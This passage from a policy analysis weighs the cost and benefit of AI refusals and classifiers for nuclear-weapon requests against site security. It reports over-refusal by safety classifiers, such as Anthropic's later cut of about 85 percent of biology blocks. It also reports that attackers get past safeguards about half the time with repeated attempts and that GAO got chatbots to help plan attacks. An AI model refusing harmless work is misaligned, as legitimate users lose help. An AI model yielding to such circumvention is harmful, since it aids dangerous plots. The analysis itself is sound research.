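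The partners needed conversations to test the classifier on, but NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to expose its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate synthetic ones, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

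In the reported test, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Anthropic rounded this to 96 percent in its announcement.

These figures imply that only about 80 of the 300 test prompts were harmless. There were no false positives, so every error was a missed concerning prompt. The misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the concerning ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts, or about 220, must have been concerning. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of these.

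Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 80 prompts 45 percent of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent would do so about 5 percent of the time. The detection rate may also not hold for real attackers, because Anthropic had refined the classifier with NNSA's feedback on synthetic prompts, and a real attacker might disguise a request in ways those prompts did not cover.

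Soon after deployment, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put them in the news. Anthropic corrected these false positives with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which looks at several flagged conversations together for more context.

The classifier also caught dangerous-looking requests from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. These requests were a better test than the synthetic prompts, because the red team had not written them with the classifier in mind. Anthropic did not report catching a real attempt to build a weapon, but such attempts are so rare that this is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

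### Why false positives matter when threats are rare

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a model, and one of them is a serious attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon. A classifier with a 94.8 percent detection rate will probably catch it. If the classifier also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will produce 10,000 false alarms a day, and on average about one flag in 10,500 will be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which Anthropic's test could not rule out, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

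In this example, a classifier that blocks every flagged conversation refuses 10,000 innocent people a day to stop one dangerous person. If it only flags conversations for review, it refuses nobody, but staff have to read the flagged conversations. Reading 10,000 a day at five minutes each takes 833 hours a day, which comes to about $18 million a year if staff cost $60 an hour.

If a second automated check correctly dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms, 100 remain. One person can review them in a little over eight hours, which lowers the yearly cost to about $180,000. But the check must not dismiss the real threat, and a careful attacker might make a dangerous conversation look like homework.

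Screening only some conversations saves money but misses more threats. In 2025 Anthropic ran its nuclear classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic. If it screened a tenth of conversations, the classifier would catch 9.5 percent of dangerous ones. A person who held 20 dangerous conversations would have an 86 percent chance of triggering it at least once, if each had an independent chance of being caught. Partial screening is therefore more useful against a long project than against a single question.

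### What NNSA spends on testing models

NNSA's work on AI models is part of the Nuclear Threat Science programme. The Department of Energy requested $200.1 million for the programme in 2027, up from $148.0 million in 2026. NNSA plans to develop and keep experts who can evaluate the nuclear and radiological knowledge of leading AI models at the appropriate classification levels. It also plans to study how open and proprietary models could improve an adversary's nuclear capabilities, and whether AI tools could undermine existing rules for protecting information.

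The $200.1 million is far more than the cost of AI testing. The same programme also studies improvised nuclear devices and stolen foreign weapons, runs experiments on explosives and nuclear materials, assesses new reactors, and exchanges classified information with Britain and France. The department lists several of these activities among the reasons for the $52.1 million increase and does not give AI testing its own budget line.

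The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million award to NNSA from a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. The award covers three projects. One automates the mapping of wildfires that could threaten nuclear sites, and another moves a tool for assessing radiation emergencies to the cloud. The third is AI infrastructure, which NNSA will use both to build its own models and to test models for nuclear risks. The fund does not publish how the money is divided, so the award does not show how much AI testing costs. As of the fund's latest update, NNSA had committed $7.8 million across all three projects.

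### An estimate of the total cost

No developer publishes what its nuclear controls cost. The table gives a rough estimate of the yearly cost for one large developer and the government experts who test its models. The inputs are assumptions, including the made-up figure of 10 million conversations a day.

| Cost | Published figure | Assumption | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | None | 5 to 20 people at $500,000 each | $2.5 million to $10 million |
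| Computation for screening | None for nuclear controls | 5,000 tokens per conversation, at 1 to 5 percent of the Fable 5.2 input price | $1.5 million to $7.3 million |
| Reviewing flags | None | 100 to 10,000 a day, five minutes each at $60 an hour | $0.2 million to $18 million |
| Wrongly refused users | None for nuclear topics | 10,000 a day, losing 10 cents to $2 each | $0.4 million to $7.3 million |
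| Government experts | Part of $200.1 million for Nuclear Threat Science | 10 to 40 people at $400,000 each | $4 million to $16 million |

The total is between about $9 million and $59 million a year, excluding the cost of NNSA's secure computers and any extra computation for data filtering and refusal training. Other developers would have their own costs but could share the government's experts and risk indicators. Anthropic has offered to share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, and this should make later classifiers cheaper to build.

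The cost of computation depends mostly on the size of the classifier. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word) for Fable 5.2. The estimate assumes a much smaller and cheaper classifier. Using a model as expensive as Fable to screen every conversation would cost $146 million a year at list prices. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools, but gives no amount. That monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, so its cost should not be counted as part of nuclear controls.

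Wrongful refusals are the hardest cost to estimate because the value of a lost answer varies so much. A student may find the same explanation in a textbook within minutes, while an engineer may lose a day's work. Passing the question to a weaker model reduces the loss because the user still gets an answer.

Evidence from other topics suggests that developers can overdo such controls at first. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure covers every protected topic and includes justified interventions. Two months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. Anthropic had evidently decided that most of the original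 blocks were unnecessary.

Better training can reduce wrongful refusals without making a model more permissive towards dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. Developers can also vet users. Anthropic gives approved organisations in life sciences and cybersecurity access to a less restricted version of its model. A similar programme for reactor engineers would spare them many refusals, but the developer would have to check applicants and watch for misuse of their accounts.

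Extending existing controls to nuclear topics should cost much less than building new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already have classifiers, reviewers and enforcement teams for other dangers. If one classifier can check for biological and nuclear risks in the same pass, it may need almost no extra computation, and most new spending would go to people with nuclear expertise.

A larger test for false positives would be an inexpensive improvement. If a classifier flagged none of 30,000 varied harmless prompts, Anthropic could be about 95 percent confident that the classifier's false-positive rate on similar prompts was below one in 10,000. Checking the labels at one minute per prompt would take 500 hours and cost about $100,000 at $200 an hour. Including prompts about current events, coursework and reactor engineering would show which legitimate users the classifier was most likely to block.

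## How much does refusing nuclear questions reduce the risk?

A refusal lowers the risk of nuclear terrorism only if the answer would have helped and the person cannot get the same help elsewhere. The benefit of AI information controls is therefore the product of three factors: how much an unrestricted model would help, the share of that help the controls block, and the share of the blocked help that the user does not get from other sources.

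Suppose a group that already has fissile material has a 0.40 chance of making a working device without AI, as in Bunn's example, and an unrestricted model would raise this to 0.44. If controls block 80 percent of the model's help and the group recovers three-quarters of the loss elsewhere, they lower its chance of success by:

0.04 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.008

The chance falls from 0.44 to 0.432, which cuts the risk of an attack by 1.8 percent.

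The 0.40 already includes whatever a group can learn from books and the internet, so those sources should not be counted again as substitutes after a refusal. The main remaining substitute is another AI model.

### How much would an unrestricted model help?

Few published trials cover nuclear terrorism. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They recruited people with little relevant training and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots. One group used only the internet, another used an unreleased AI model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

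The nuclear part of the trial had 135 participants, none of whom had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. Each played a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and take it across a border. The trial mainly tested the acquisition stage of a plot, since participants did not have to design or build a device.

The model gave no "material uplift" in the nuclear part, although the experts rated its instruction as at least as good as an expert teacher's in 26 percent of the plans made with it. Good explanations did not produce much better plans. In the radiological part, which concerned spreading radioactive material, the model did give material uplift. Amazon then added training against such requests and updated its content filters. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

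The nuclear result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. An uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. That would be ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. In Bunn's example, a model that raised the chance of acquiring nuclear material from 20 to 29 percent would fall below this threshold but increase the risk of an attack by 45 percent.

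A trial would also have to be very large to detect a small uplift. If participants were graded only pass or fail, distinguishing a 44 percent success rate from 40 percent would take about 2,400 people in each group. Expert grades carry more information, but 135 people are probably still too few to rule out an effect of that size.

A better plan does not always mean a more dangerous plotter. Nobody carried out the plans, and experts grading a document cannot see whether its author would lose their nerve, trust an informer or buy worthless material. The people recruited to write the plans also differed from the groups that specialists worry about most. A group with its own physicist needs less explanation, but can better spot a model's mistakes and use its correct answers.

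### Can a model know what it was never taught?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has questioned whether current models could help much with nuclear weapons. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker call the concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction hypothetical and argue that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The most sensitive facts about nuclear weapons are classified, so a model trained on public text should not know them. If so, the model could not give the help that a nuclear classifier is meant to block.

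AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes how AI models could come to reveal sensitive nuclear data. AI companies want to use their models to speed up reactor licensing, and OpenAI has a partnership with the US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security. If companies train models on sensitive nuclear data, the models will absorb some of it, and attackers may be able to extract it. On this view, the most valuable control is keeping such data out of general-purpose models, and refusals matter much less.

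In its published case for the classifier, Anthropic argued that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether they can supply dangerous technical knowledge. It had made a similar forecast a year earlier. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that in October 2024 the company said models had come substantially closer to posing real risks in cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Neither statement directly addresses Khlaaf's point about missing data, because a more capable model trained on the same public text would still lack the secret data.

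The strict version of Khlaaf's claim has become much harder to defend. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) cited research in which models produced new proofs, chemical reaction mechanisms and algorithmic shortcuts. Models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the two had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. A model that can work out new results might also work out some facts that governments keep secret.

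However, AI models' success in mathematics and software does not fully carry over to weapons work. A model can check a proof or run a program, but it cannot test a physical device. A group without expertise would have trouble telling a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and might discover the mistake only when the device failed.

The argument about secret data also matters less for a crude device than for a modern warhead. According to the 1977 congressional study, a small group might be able to build a crude device without any secret literature. If that is right, a model can be useful with public material alone. It would most help a group that has fissile material and the skills to build things, but no one who can make sense of the literature. Such groups may be very rare.

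### What secrecy hides

NNSA could test Khlaaf's argument by checking whether a model produces correct classified facts that are not in its training data. Its experts may already have done so, but no results have been published. Outsiders therefore do not know how often the models' answers were right, whether newer models did better than older ones, or how much the answers would add to what someone could learn from a good library.

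Anthropic and NNSA's later actions are weak evidence of what they found. They built a classifier after a year of testing, which might mean that the testers saw something worrying, but it might equally have been an inexpensive precaution. Anthropic also kept releasing more capable models, which might mean that the results were reassuring or that the company trusted its controls.

Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) points out that secrecy also makes it hard for developers to decide what level of ability is too dangerous. An opinion article in TIME suggests that AI companies have retreated from some safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to fulfil them. The article gives no direct evidence of that motive, but a company would find it hard to promise to stay below a threshold it is not allowed to measure.

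### How much of the help do controls block?

Anthropic's classifier caught about 95 percent of concerning prompts in a small test, but this doesn't measure the share of useful help it blocks, partly because people can try again. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, safeguards that stopped 93 percent of them would still fail against about half the attackers. The report gives this figure alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, so it is only a rough guide to nuclear refusals.

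US government assessments are similar. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (November 2026) reported that GAO had obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite initial refusals.

A larger gap may come from help that looks innocent. Any secret technical project requires people to read scientific papers, learn basic engineering, manage money and coordinate with each other. A model can help with all of this without being asked about weapons. Suppose 60 percent of a model's uplift comes from such general help and 40 percent from answers that a nuclear classifier could flag. A classifier that blocks 95 percent of those answers would remove only 38 percent of the uplift. Nobody has measured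 the real proportions. Blocking the general help too would make the model much less useful to everyone else.

Controls can also reduce the risk by helping to detect and deter groups that want a nuclear weapon. If a developer notices a series of alarming questions, closes the account and alerts the authorities, police may find the group even if it already had all the information it needed. Fear of exposure may keep other groups from using commercial models. These benefits depend on the developer following up when a classifier flags a conversation, so refusing without keeping a record would provide little of either.

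### Books and other models

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to Princeton CITP, the US government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. The case shows that a motivated student could learn a lot from ordinary libraries fifty years ago, though not that the design would have worked, since Phillips never built anything. The government's reaction suggests that officials thought a well-organised collection of public facts could be sensitive even if each fact was not, and AI models are good at collecting and organising facts.

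The closest substitute for a refused answer is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No company can monitor such a model's users or close their accounts, and Lackner and Kara warn that malicious users can easily disable its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that they catch up in only a few months.

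Controls on closed models can therefore withhold only the extra help that the best closed models give beyond the best open ones. In the example at the start, an unrestricted closed model raised a group's chance of making a device by four percentage points. If an open model would raise it by three, even perfect controls on every closed model would prevent only one percentage point of the increase.

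How long that difference lasts depends on how uplift grows. If each generation of models gives noticeably more help than the last, closed models will always have extra help to withhold. If uplift levels off, because a group's remaining problems are fissile material, workshop skills and secrecy, open models will soon give the same help and the controls will provide almost no protection. A dangerous ability could also appear suddenly in the newest closed models. The controls would then be most valuable in the months before open models acquired it, which governments could use to prepare, for example by securing vulnerable sites.

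The existence of other sources is not a good enough reason to abandon controls. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that an existing, unmitigated risk cannot excuse an equally careless approach to AI models. If every developer reasoned that someone else would answer, nobody would refuse. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered release of open-weight models, tied to demonstrated safety. If that kept dangerous nuclear help out of open models, refusals by closed models would become more valuable because users would have fewer alternatives.

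### When a refusal prevents and when it only delays

A refusal prevents an attack if the group planning it gives up, runs out of time, or makes a mistake without the answer that ruins the plan. This is most likely with an impulsive or poorly organised group, which may not know how to find or judge another source. It is also more likely if no public source gives equivalent help.

A patient group with money and technical staff can look elsewhere or wait for a better open model, so a refusal only delays it. The delay can still reduce the risk by giving police more time to find the group. Suppose the group has stolen material and is working on a device. The theft has probably already started a search, and the group must keep its material hidden and its members loyal. If police have a 5 percent chance of finding the group each month, a six-month delay gives them a 26 percent chance of finding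 it during the extra time.

The same delay reduces the risk much less if it comes before a theft. A group that has not yet stolen anything can wait with little risk of discovery, particularly if its members are only reading. Refusals therefore help most against groups that already have fissile material, which are the rarest kind. A group that prepares more slowly before a theft might still miss a brief opportunity, such as an insider's temporary access to a vault.

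### Help with theft and sabotage

The specialists Lackner and Kara consulted warned that AI models might also help a group acquire nuclear material. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum, which paid for the work, brought them together with AI developers in virtual meetings in July and October 2025. The participants focused on the theft of Category I material and on sabotage of a nuclear facility that releases dangerous amounts of radiation.

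The civilian nuclear industry publishes a lot about its facilities because regulators, courts and local residents need to scrutinise them. Few attackers could make use of so much technical material, which gave the sites some accidental protection that AI models may now erode. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned that models could help attackers deceive or manipulate a site's staff.

The participants expected models to make existing kinds of attack easier and did not foresee entirely new ones. An attacker would probably still need physical access to a high-risk site, where guards, barriers and alarms work the same way whether or not AI helped with the plan. Amazon's trial is consistent with a modest effect at the acquisition stage, although its smuggling scenario provides little evidence about attacks on guarded facilities.

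In Bunn's example, theft by outsiders and theft with an insider's help account for 0.13 of the 0.20 chance of acquiring material. If AI made both kinds of theft 10 percent more likely to succeed, the chance of acquiring material would rise to 0.213 and the risk of an attack would increase by 6.5 percent. Controls that removed half of AI's help, with no substitute available, would cut this higher risk by about 3 percent. The 10 percent is an assumption, but the example shows why an estimate that covers only device-making can miss part of the controls' benefit.

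To get this benefit, developers would need controls that go beyond weapons questions. Lackner and Kara recommend that developers stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information that a site has not made public. This will be hard without refusing journalists, safety campaigners and people living near a reactor, who have good reasons to ask about it.

Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community. Facilities differ too much, and too much about them is secret, for AI developers to anticipate every misuse, and some developers will release models without adequate safeguards. Site operators can review what they publish, train staff to recognise AI-assisted deception and test their defences against better-informed attackers. These measures work no matter which model an attacker uses. Their main drawback is reduced openness, since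 information that would help an attacker may also help the public judge whether a plant is safe. Operators also cannot recall what they have already published.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum gave another reason to prioritize the security of facilities over the capabilities of AI models. It said that knowledge that is harmful by itself is difficult to identify in the nuclear field, unlike in biology or chemistry.

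The Forum's preference for securing facilities depends partly on what the workshops covered. The organisers left out weapon design because the participants could not discuss it properly without classified information. The discussions are good evidence that AI help with theft and sabotage deserves attention, but they could not show that help with weapon design deserves less. The argument that fissile material is the bottleneck therefore has to rest on older evidence about how terrorists could build a bomb.

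### How wide is the range?

The evidence does not support a single estimate of the benefit, so the table applies the formula to three sets of assumptions about making a device. In all three, the chance of success without AI is 0.40 and every group would use a model if it could.

| Case | Chance with an unrestricted model | Share of help blocked | Share of blocked help recovered elsewhere | Cut in the risk of an attack |
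|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.404 | 50 percent | 90 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Middle | 0.44 | 80 percent | 75 percent | 1.8 percent |
| High | 0.60 | 90 percent | 25 percent | 22.5 percent |

The high case is about 450 times the low one, mostly because the assumed uplift rises from 1 percent of the original chance to 50 percent. The high case also assumes that open models lag far behind in nuclear help, which is hard to reconcile with a general gap of less than a year. Khlaaf's argument supports the low case or a lower estimate. The middle case is an illustration and has no better evidence than the others.

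Better classifiers can do little to narrow this range. In the middle case, raising the share blocked from 80 to 100 percent would increase the risk reduction only from 1.8 to 2.3 percent, while lowering the share recovered elsewhere from 75 to 50 percent would double it from 1.8 to 3.6 percent. If those figures are roughly right, developers would gain more from agreeing on common limits for open and closed models than from perfecting one company's refusals.

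### Why governments are a different case

A government can build enrichment plants and reactors to make its own fissile material, so lack of knowledge may hold it back more than it would a terrorist group. Allison and Herzog worry that AI could replace some of the skilled staff a secret weapons programme needs to produce material and design a weapon. Inspectors watch for material production because it usually requires large, visible plants, but weapon design can take place in small laboratories, where outsiders are much less likely to notice it.

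But governments can have the technical knowledge and still not build nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce fissile material and have chosen not to make weapons. They also cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who argues that governments often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is easier to adopt than specialised machinery because many countries already have people who use it.

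Refusals by commercial models would probably do little to stop a determined government, which can employ scientists, run open-weight models on its own computers and train them on its own data. It also doesn't have to hide from its own police. A poorer country with few specialists might depend more on commercial models, but it would still need industrial plants to make the fissile material.

### Allison and Herzog's model of secret programmes

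To explore whether AI will make secret weapons programmes easier to hide, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of a race between concealment and detection. The concealment score covers AI and other technologies that could help a secret programme, such as 3D printing and precision machining. The detection score covers inspections, satellites and other monitoring. The difference between the two is the Relative Advantage Index:

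advantage = concealment − detection

Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. These scores have no units and are not measurements. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect a general view that detection is currently ahead. They describe the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast.

The concealment score grows quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. It initially doubles every 36 months in the "Limited AI" scenario, every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". Detection improves by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. A more ambitious "moonshot" programme adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and also makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores.

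In the model, governments start an average of one secret programme every twenty years. Inspectors find practically all of them when detection is well ahead of concealment, but only 10 percent when concealment is well ahead. The table gives the published probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years. The crossover times follow from the model's formulas.

| Scenario | Concealment overtakes detection | Probability in ten years | Probability with the moonshot |
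|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | After 6.3 years | 16 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Disruptive AI | After 4.4 years | 23 percent | 12 percent |
| Transformative AI | After 1.1 years | 33 percent | 32 percent |

Almost all the risk comes after the crossover. From then on, governments start 0.05 programmes a year and 90 percent of them escape detection, which gives 0.045 undetected programmes a year. In the Transformative scenario this continues for 8.9 years, so the expected total is 0.40. The probability of at least one undetected programme is 1 − e^−0.40, or 33 percent.

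The crossover also explains the moonshot's uneven results. With transformative AI, the moonshot delays the crossover by only about four months. With limited AI, it keeps detection ahead of concealment for the whole decade, but concealment overtakes detection about four months after the decade ends. The near-zero probability therefore depends heavily on stopping the calculation at ten years.

Allison and Herzog also consider what happens if governments become bolder when they think they can avoid detection. The rate of attempts can then quadruple once concealment is far enough ahead of detection, and the ten-year probability in the Transformative scenario reaches 76 percent, or 59 percent with the moonshot. They conclude that better detection is a good investment if AI progresses moderately. If it progresses very fast, they favour export controls, limits on releasing model weights and efforts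 to reduce countries' desire for nuclear weapons.

The detection formula does not quite match its stated basis. Allison and Herzog say they chose its steepness to fit the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions of material. But at the starting gap of 30 points, the formula gives a detection rate above 99.99 percent. The rate falls to 90 percent only when concealment is about five points behind detection. In the model, risk is therefore almost zero today and changes rapidly around the crossover, so the starting scores and growth rates, which are unmeasured, largely determine when the danger begins.

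These probabilities are for government programmes escaping detection, whether or not anyone ever uses a weapon. They don't measure the risk of nuclear terrorism, because the model has no term for stealing material or for a terrorist group's chance of making a crude device. Many of the detection tools it includes, such as satellites used to find large plants, would be of little use for finding a few people with stolen uranium.

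The model also cannot measure the effect of refusals, because it combines AI with other technologies in a single score. Slowing the growth of that score from the Transformative to the Disruptive rate would lower the ten-year probability from 33 to 23 percent. Controls would have to slow everything the score represents to achieve this, including open-weight models and manufacturing tools that no AI developer controls.

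## Which buys more risk reduction at the margin?

Nobody has measured how much AI controls lower a group's chance of making a nuclear device, or how much another round of site security upgrades would lower its chance of acquiring material. Comparing the two requires both numbers, so this section assumes illustrative values. It starts from Bunn's example, in which the risk of a nuclear terrorist attack over ten years is 29 percent.

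Suppose unrestricted AI models raised a group's chance of making a working device from 0.4 to 0.5. The ten-year risk would rise from 29 to about 35 percent. Controls that blocked half of this help would lower the group's chance to 0.45 and the ten-year risk to about 32 percent, a reduction of 3 percentage points.

Bunn's package of security upgrades reduces the risk by 15 percentage points in the original example. The table gives the ten-year risk if AI is available to terrorists, with and without each measure.

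| | Original site security | Bunn's upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 35.3 percent | 17.3 percent |
| Controls block half of AI's help | 32.3 percent | 15.7 percent |

The upgrades remove about six times as much risk as the controls, but they are a far larger undertaking. The estimate for the upgrades is for a worldwide campaign under 2006 conditions, and Bunn later put the initial cost of securing all the world's stocks at $4 billion to $8 billion. Governments have since done much of that work, so new spending cannot achieve the same 15-point reduction again.

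The controls reduce risk by 3.0 points with the original site security but by only 1.6 points after the upgrades, although they cut the risk per attempt by 10 percent in both cases.

AI controls also affect the value of stopping a theft. Bunn valued preventing one successful theft at $1.12 trillion, the chance of then making and delivering a bomb (0.4 × 0.7) multiplied by a loss of $4 trillion. That value would be $1.4 trillion with unrestricted AI and $1.26 trillion with the controls, so governments have more reason to spend on guards if the controls work badly.

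### The per-dollar rule

Equal percentage cuts at the two stages remove equal risk, so AI controls are the better buy if:

percent cut in making a device ÷ cost of AI controls > percent cut in acquiring material ÷ cost of material security

If $86 million, the whole 2026 budget of NNSA's International Nuclear Security programme, bought upgrades that cut the chance of acquiring material by 5 percent, each 1 percent reduction would cost $17.2 million. A $10 million AI control would be equally cost-effective if it cut the chance of making a device by about 0.6 percent, for example from 0.500 to 0.497.

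If the control cut risk by 1 percent, it would cost $10 million per percent and reduce more risk per dollar than the upgrades, but it would still remove only a fifth as much risk in total. A developer could not get a 5 percent cut by spending $50 million on five such controls, because the later ones would mostly catch requests that the first had already caught. A cheap measure with a small effect is worth buying first, but most of the money still has to go to other measures.

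A budget officer might consider giving the AI control $10 million of the $86 million for upgrades. If the effect of the upgrades shrank in proportion, they would cut acquisition by 4.4 percent instead of 5. Adding the control's 1 percent would bring the total cut to 5.4 percent, so the move would be worthwhile. If the control achieved only 0.3 percent, the total would be 4.7 percent, and it would be better to keep the money in upgrades.

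Congress is considering changes of about this size. According to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill for 2027 would give NNSA's nonproliferation account $282 million less than in 2026. If the committee spread the cut evenly, International Nuclear Security would lose about $10 million. At the assumed rate, that money would have reduced the chance of acquiring material by 0.6 percent.

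The assumed 5 percent is optimistic. Bunn's worldwide estimate implies an initial cost of $80 million to $160 million for each percent of risk reduction, so $86 million would reduce risk by only 0.5 to 1.1 percent. A 5 percent reduction would require spending the money on the few sites that thieves were most likely to choose. Bunn argued in 2006 that modest spending on the most vulnerable sites could more than halve the success rate of theft, but some of the sites he had in mind have since improved their security or given up their material.

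The $10 million cost for the AI control may also be optimistic. The rough estimate for one large developer, including government testers, was $9 million to $59 million a year. If refusals cut risk by 1.8 percent, the middle case, the cost is $5 million to $32 million per percent. The $17.2 million for fissile material security falls within this range, so neither option is clearly more cost-effective on these figures.

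One developer's controls would not achieve the full 1.8 percent risk reduction, however, because a user refused by one company could try another's model. If five developers each needed similar controls and shared the government's experts, the total cost would be roughly $27 million to $229 million a year, or $15 million to $126 million per percent of risk reduction. AI controls would then be more cost-effective than material security only near the bottom of the cost range.

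These are average costs for a whole system of controls, but a developer that already has one must decide whether to improve it. In the middle case, raising the share of help blocked from 80 to 100 percent would cut the remaining risk by less than 0.5 percent. At $17.2 million per percent, even a perfect classifier would justify no more than about $8 million a year in extra spending.

### Break-even points

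A measure can reduce more risk per dollar than the alternative and still not be worth its cost. Schneier (2011), in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, quotes Mueller and Stewart's complaint that officials judge terrorism by relative risk instead of absolute risk. Their break-even method avoids this and can also show how much a measure must reduce risk to justify its cost.

If an attack would cause a loss of $4 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening per decade, the expected loss is $4 billion a year. A measure costing $10 million a year must cut the risk by 0.25 percent to pay for itself, and one costing $86 million a year must cut it by about 2.2 percent.

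| Chance of an attack in ten years | Expected loss per year | Cut needed for $10 million | Cut needed for $86 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 percent | $117 billion | 0.009 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 1 percent | $4 billion | 0.25 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 0.1 percent | $400 million | 2.5 percent | 22 percent |

At a 1 percent chance per decade, upgrades that cut the risk by 5 percent would be worth $200 million a year, more than twice their cost. A 1.8 percent cut from AI controls would be worth $73 million. In the low case for AI controls, a 0.05 percent cut would be worth $2 million, so even a $10 million control would cost more than it is worth.

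Some forecasters put the risk near this level. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 62 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that a non-test nuclear detonation by a non-state actor would kill someone by 2030 (*Will a non-test nuclear detonation by a non-state actor cause at least...*, 2021). With a little over four years left as of August 2025, that was equivalent to about 2.3 percent per decade. At that rate, the break-even cuts are a little under half those in the middle row. The forecast is imprecise because the site shows whole percentages, and the question would also count a failed device that killed one person.

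The assumed damage matters as much as the probability. Weinzierl assumed an attack would cost $1 trillion. With that figure and a 1 percent chance of an attack per decade, the risk reduction needed to break even rises to 1 percent for $10 million of spending and 8.6 percent for $86 million. The upgrades would no longer pay for themselves if their effect lasted only one year.

Weinzierl assumed that a programme would permanently lower the yearly probability of an attack. If an attack cost $1 trillion, lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 percent was worth at most about $80 billion, and lowering it only to 0.4 percent was worth at most about $30 billion. If an attack cost $2 trillion, the $80 billion limit rose to about $170 billion. Weinzierl required a 5 percent return, and the results are consistent with the cost of an attack growing by almost 3 percent a year.

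Such calculations can change sign with the assumed probability and cost of an attack. In a student paper, *Toward a Cost-Benefit Analysis of Nuclear Terrorism Prevention Technology*, Willcoxon, Springer and colleagues (2005) considered scanning every container bound for the United States, at $10 billion a year for ten years. They assumed scanning would reduce the ten-year probability of an attack to 9 percent. If the probability was 50 percent without scanning and an attack cost $1 trillion, the programme had a net benefit of $310 billion. If the probability was 35 percent and an attack cost $250 billion, it had a net loss of $35 billion.

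Most of that difference comes from the damage estimate. With the lower probability and the higher damage, the programme would still have a net benefit of $160 billion. The method also fails at low probabilities, because a programme that always leaves a 9 percent risk would increase a risk that started at 1 percent. Assuming that the programme reduces risk by a fixed percentage avoids this problem.

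### How long the protection lasts

The 0.6 percent threshold for AI controls assumes that both measures last one year. AI controls do require new spending every year, because reviewers draw salaries and each new model needs testing, but a stronger vault keeps working long after the government has paid for it.

If $86 million of upgrades cut acquisition by 5 percent for ten years, they would cost about $1.7 million a year for each percent of reduction. To match them, an AI control costing $10 million a year would have to cut the chance of making a device by 5.8 percent. If the same spending instead removed material that would have been at risk for twenty years, the threshold would be 11.6 percent. With interest at 5 percent, the two thresholds fall to 4.7 and 7.6 percent.

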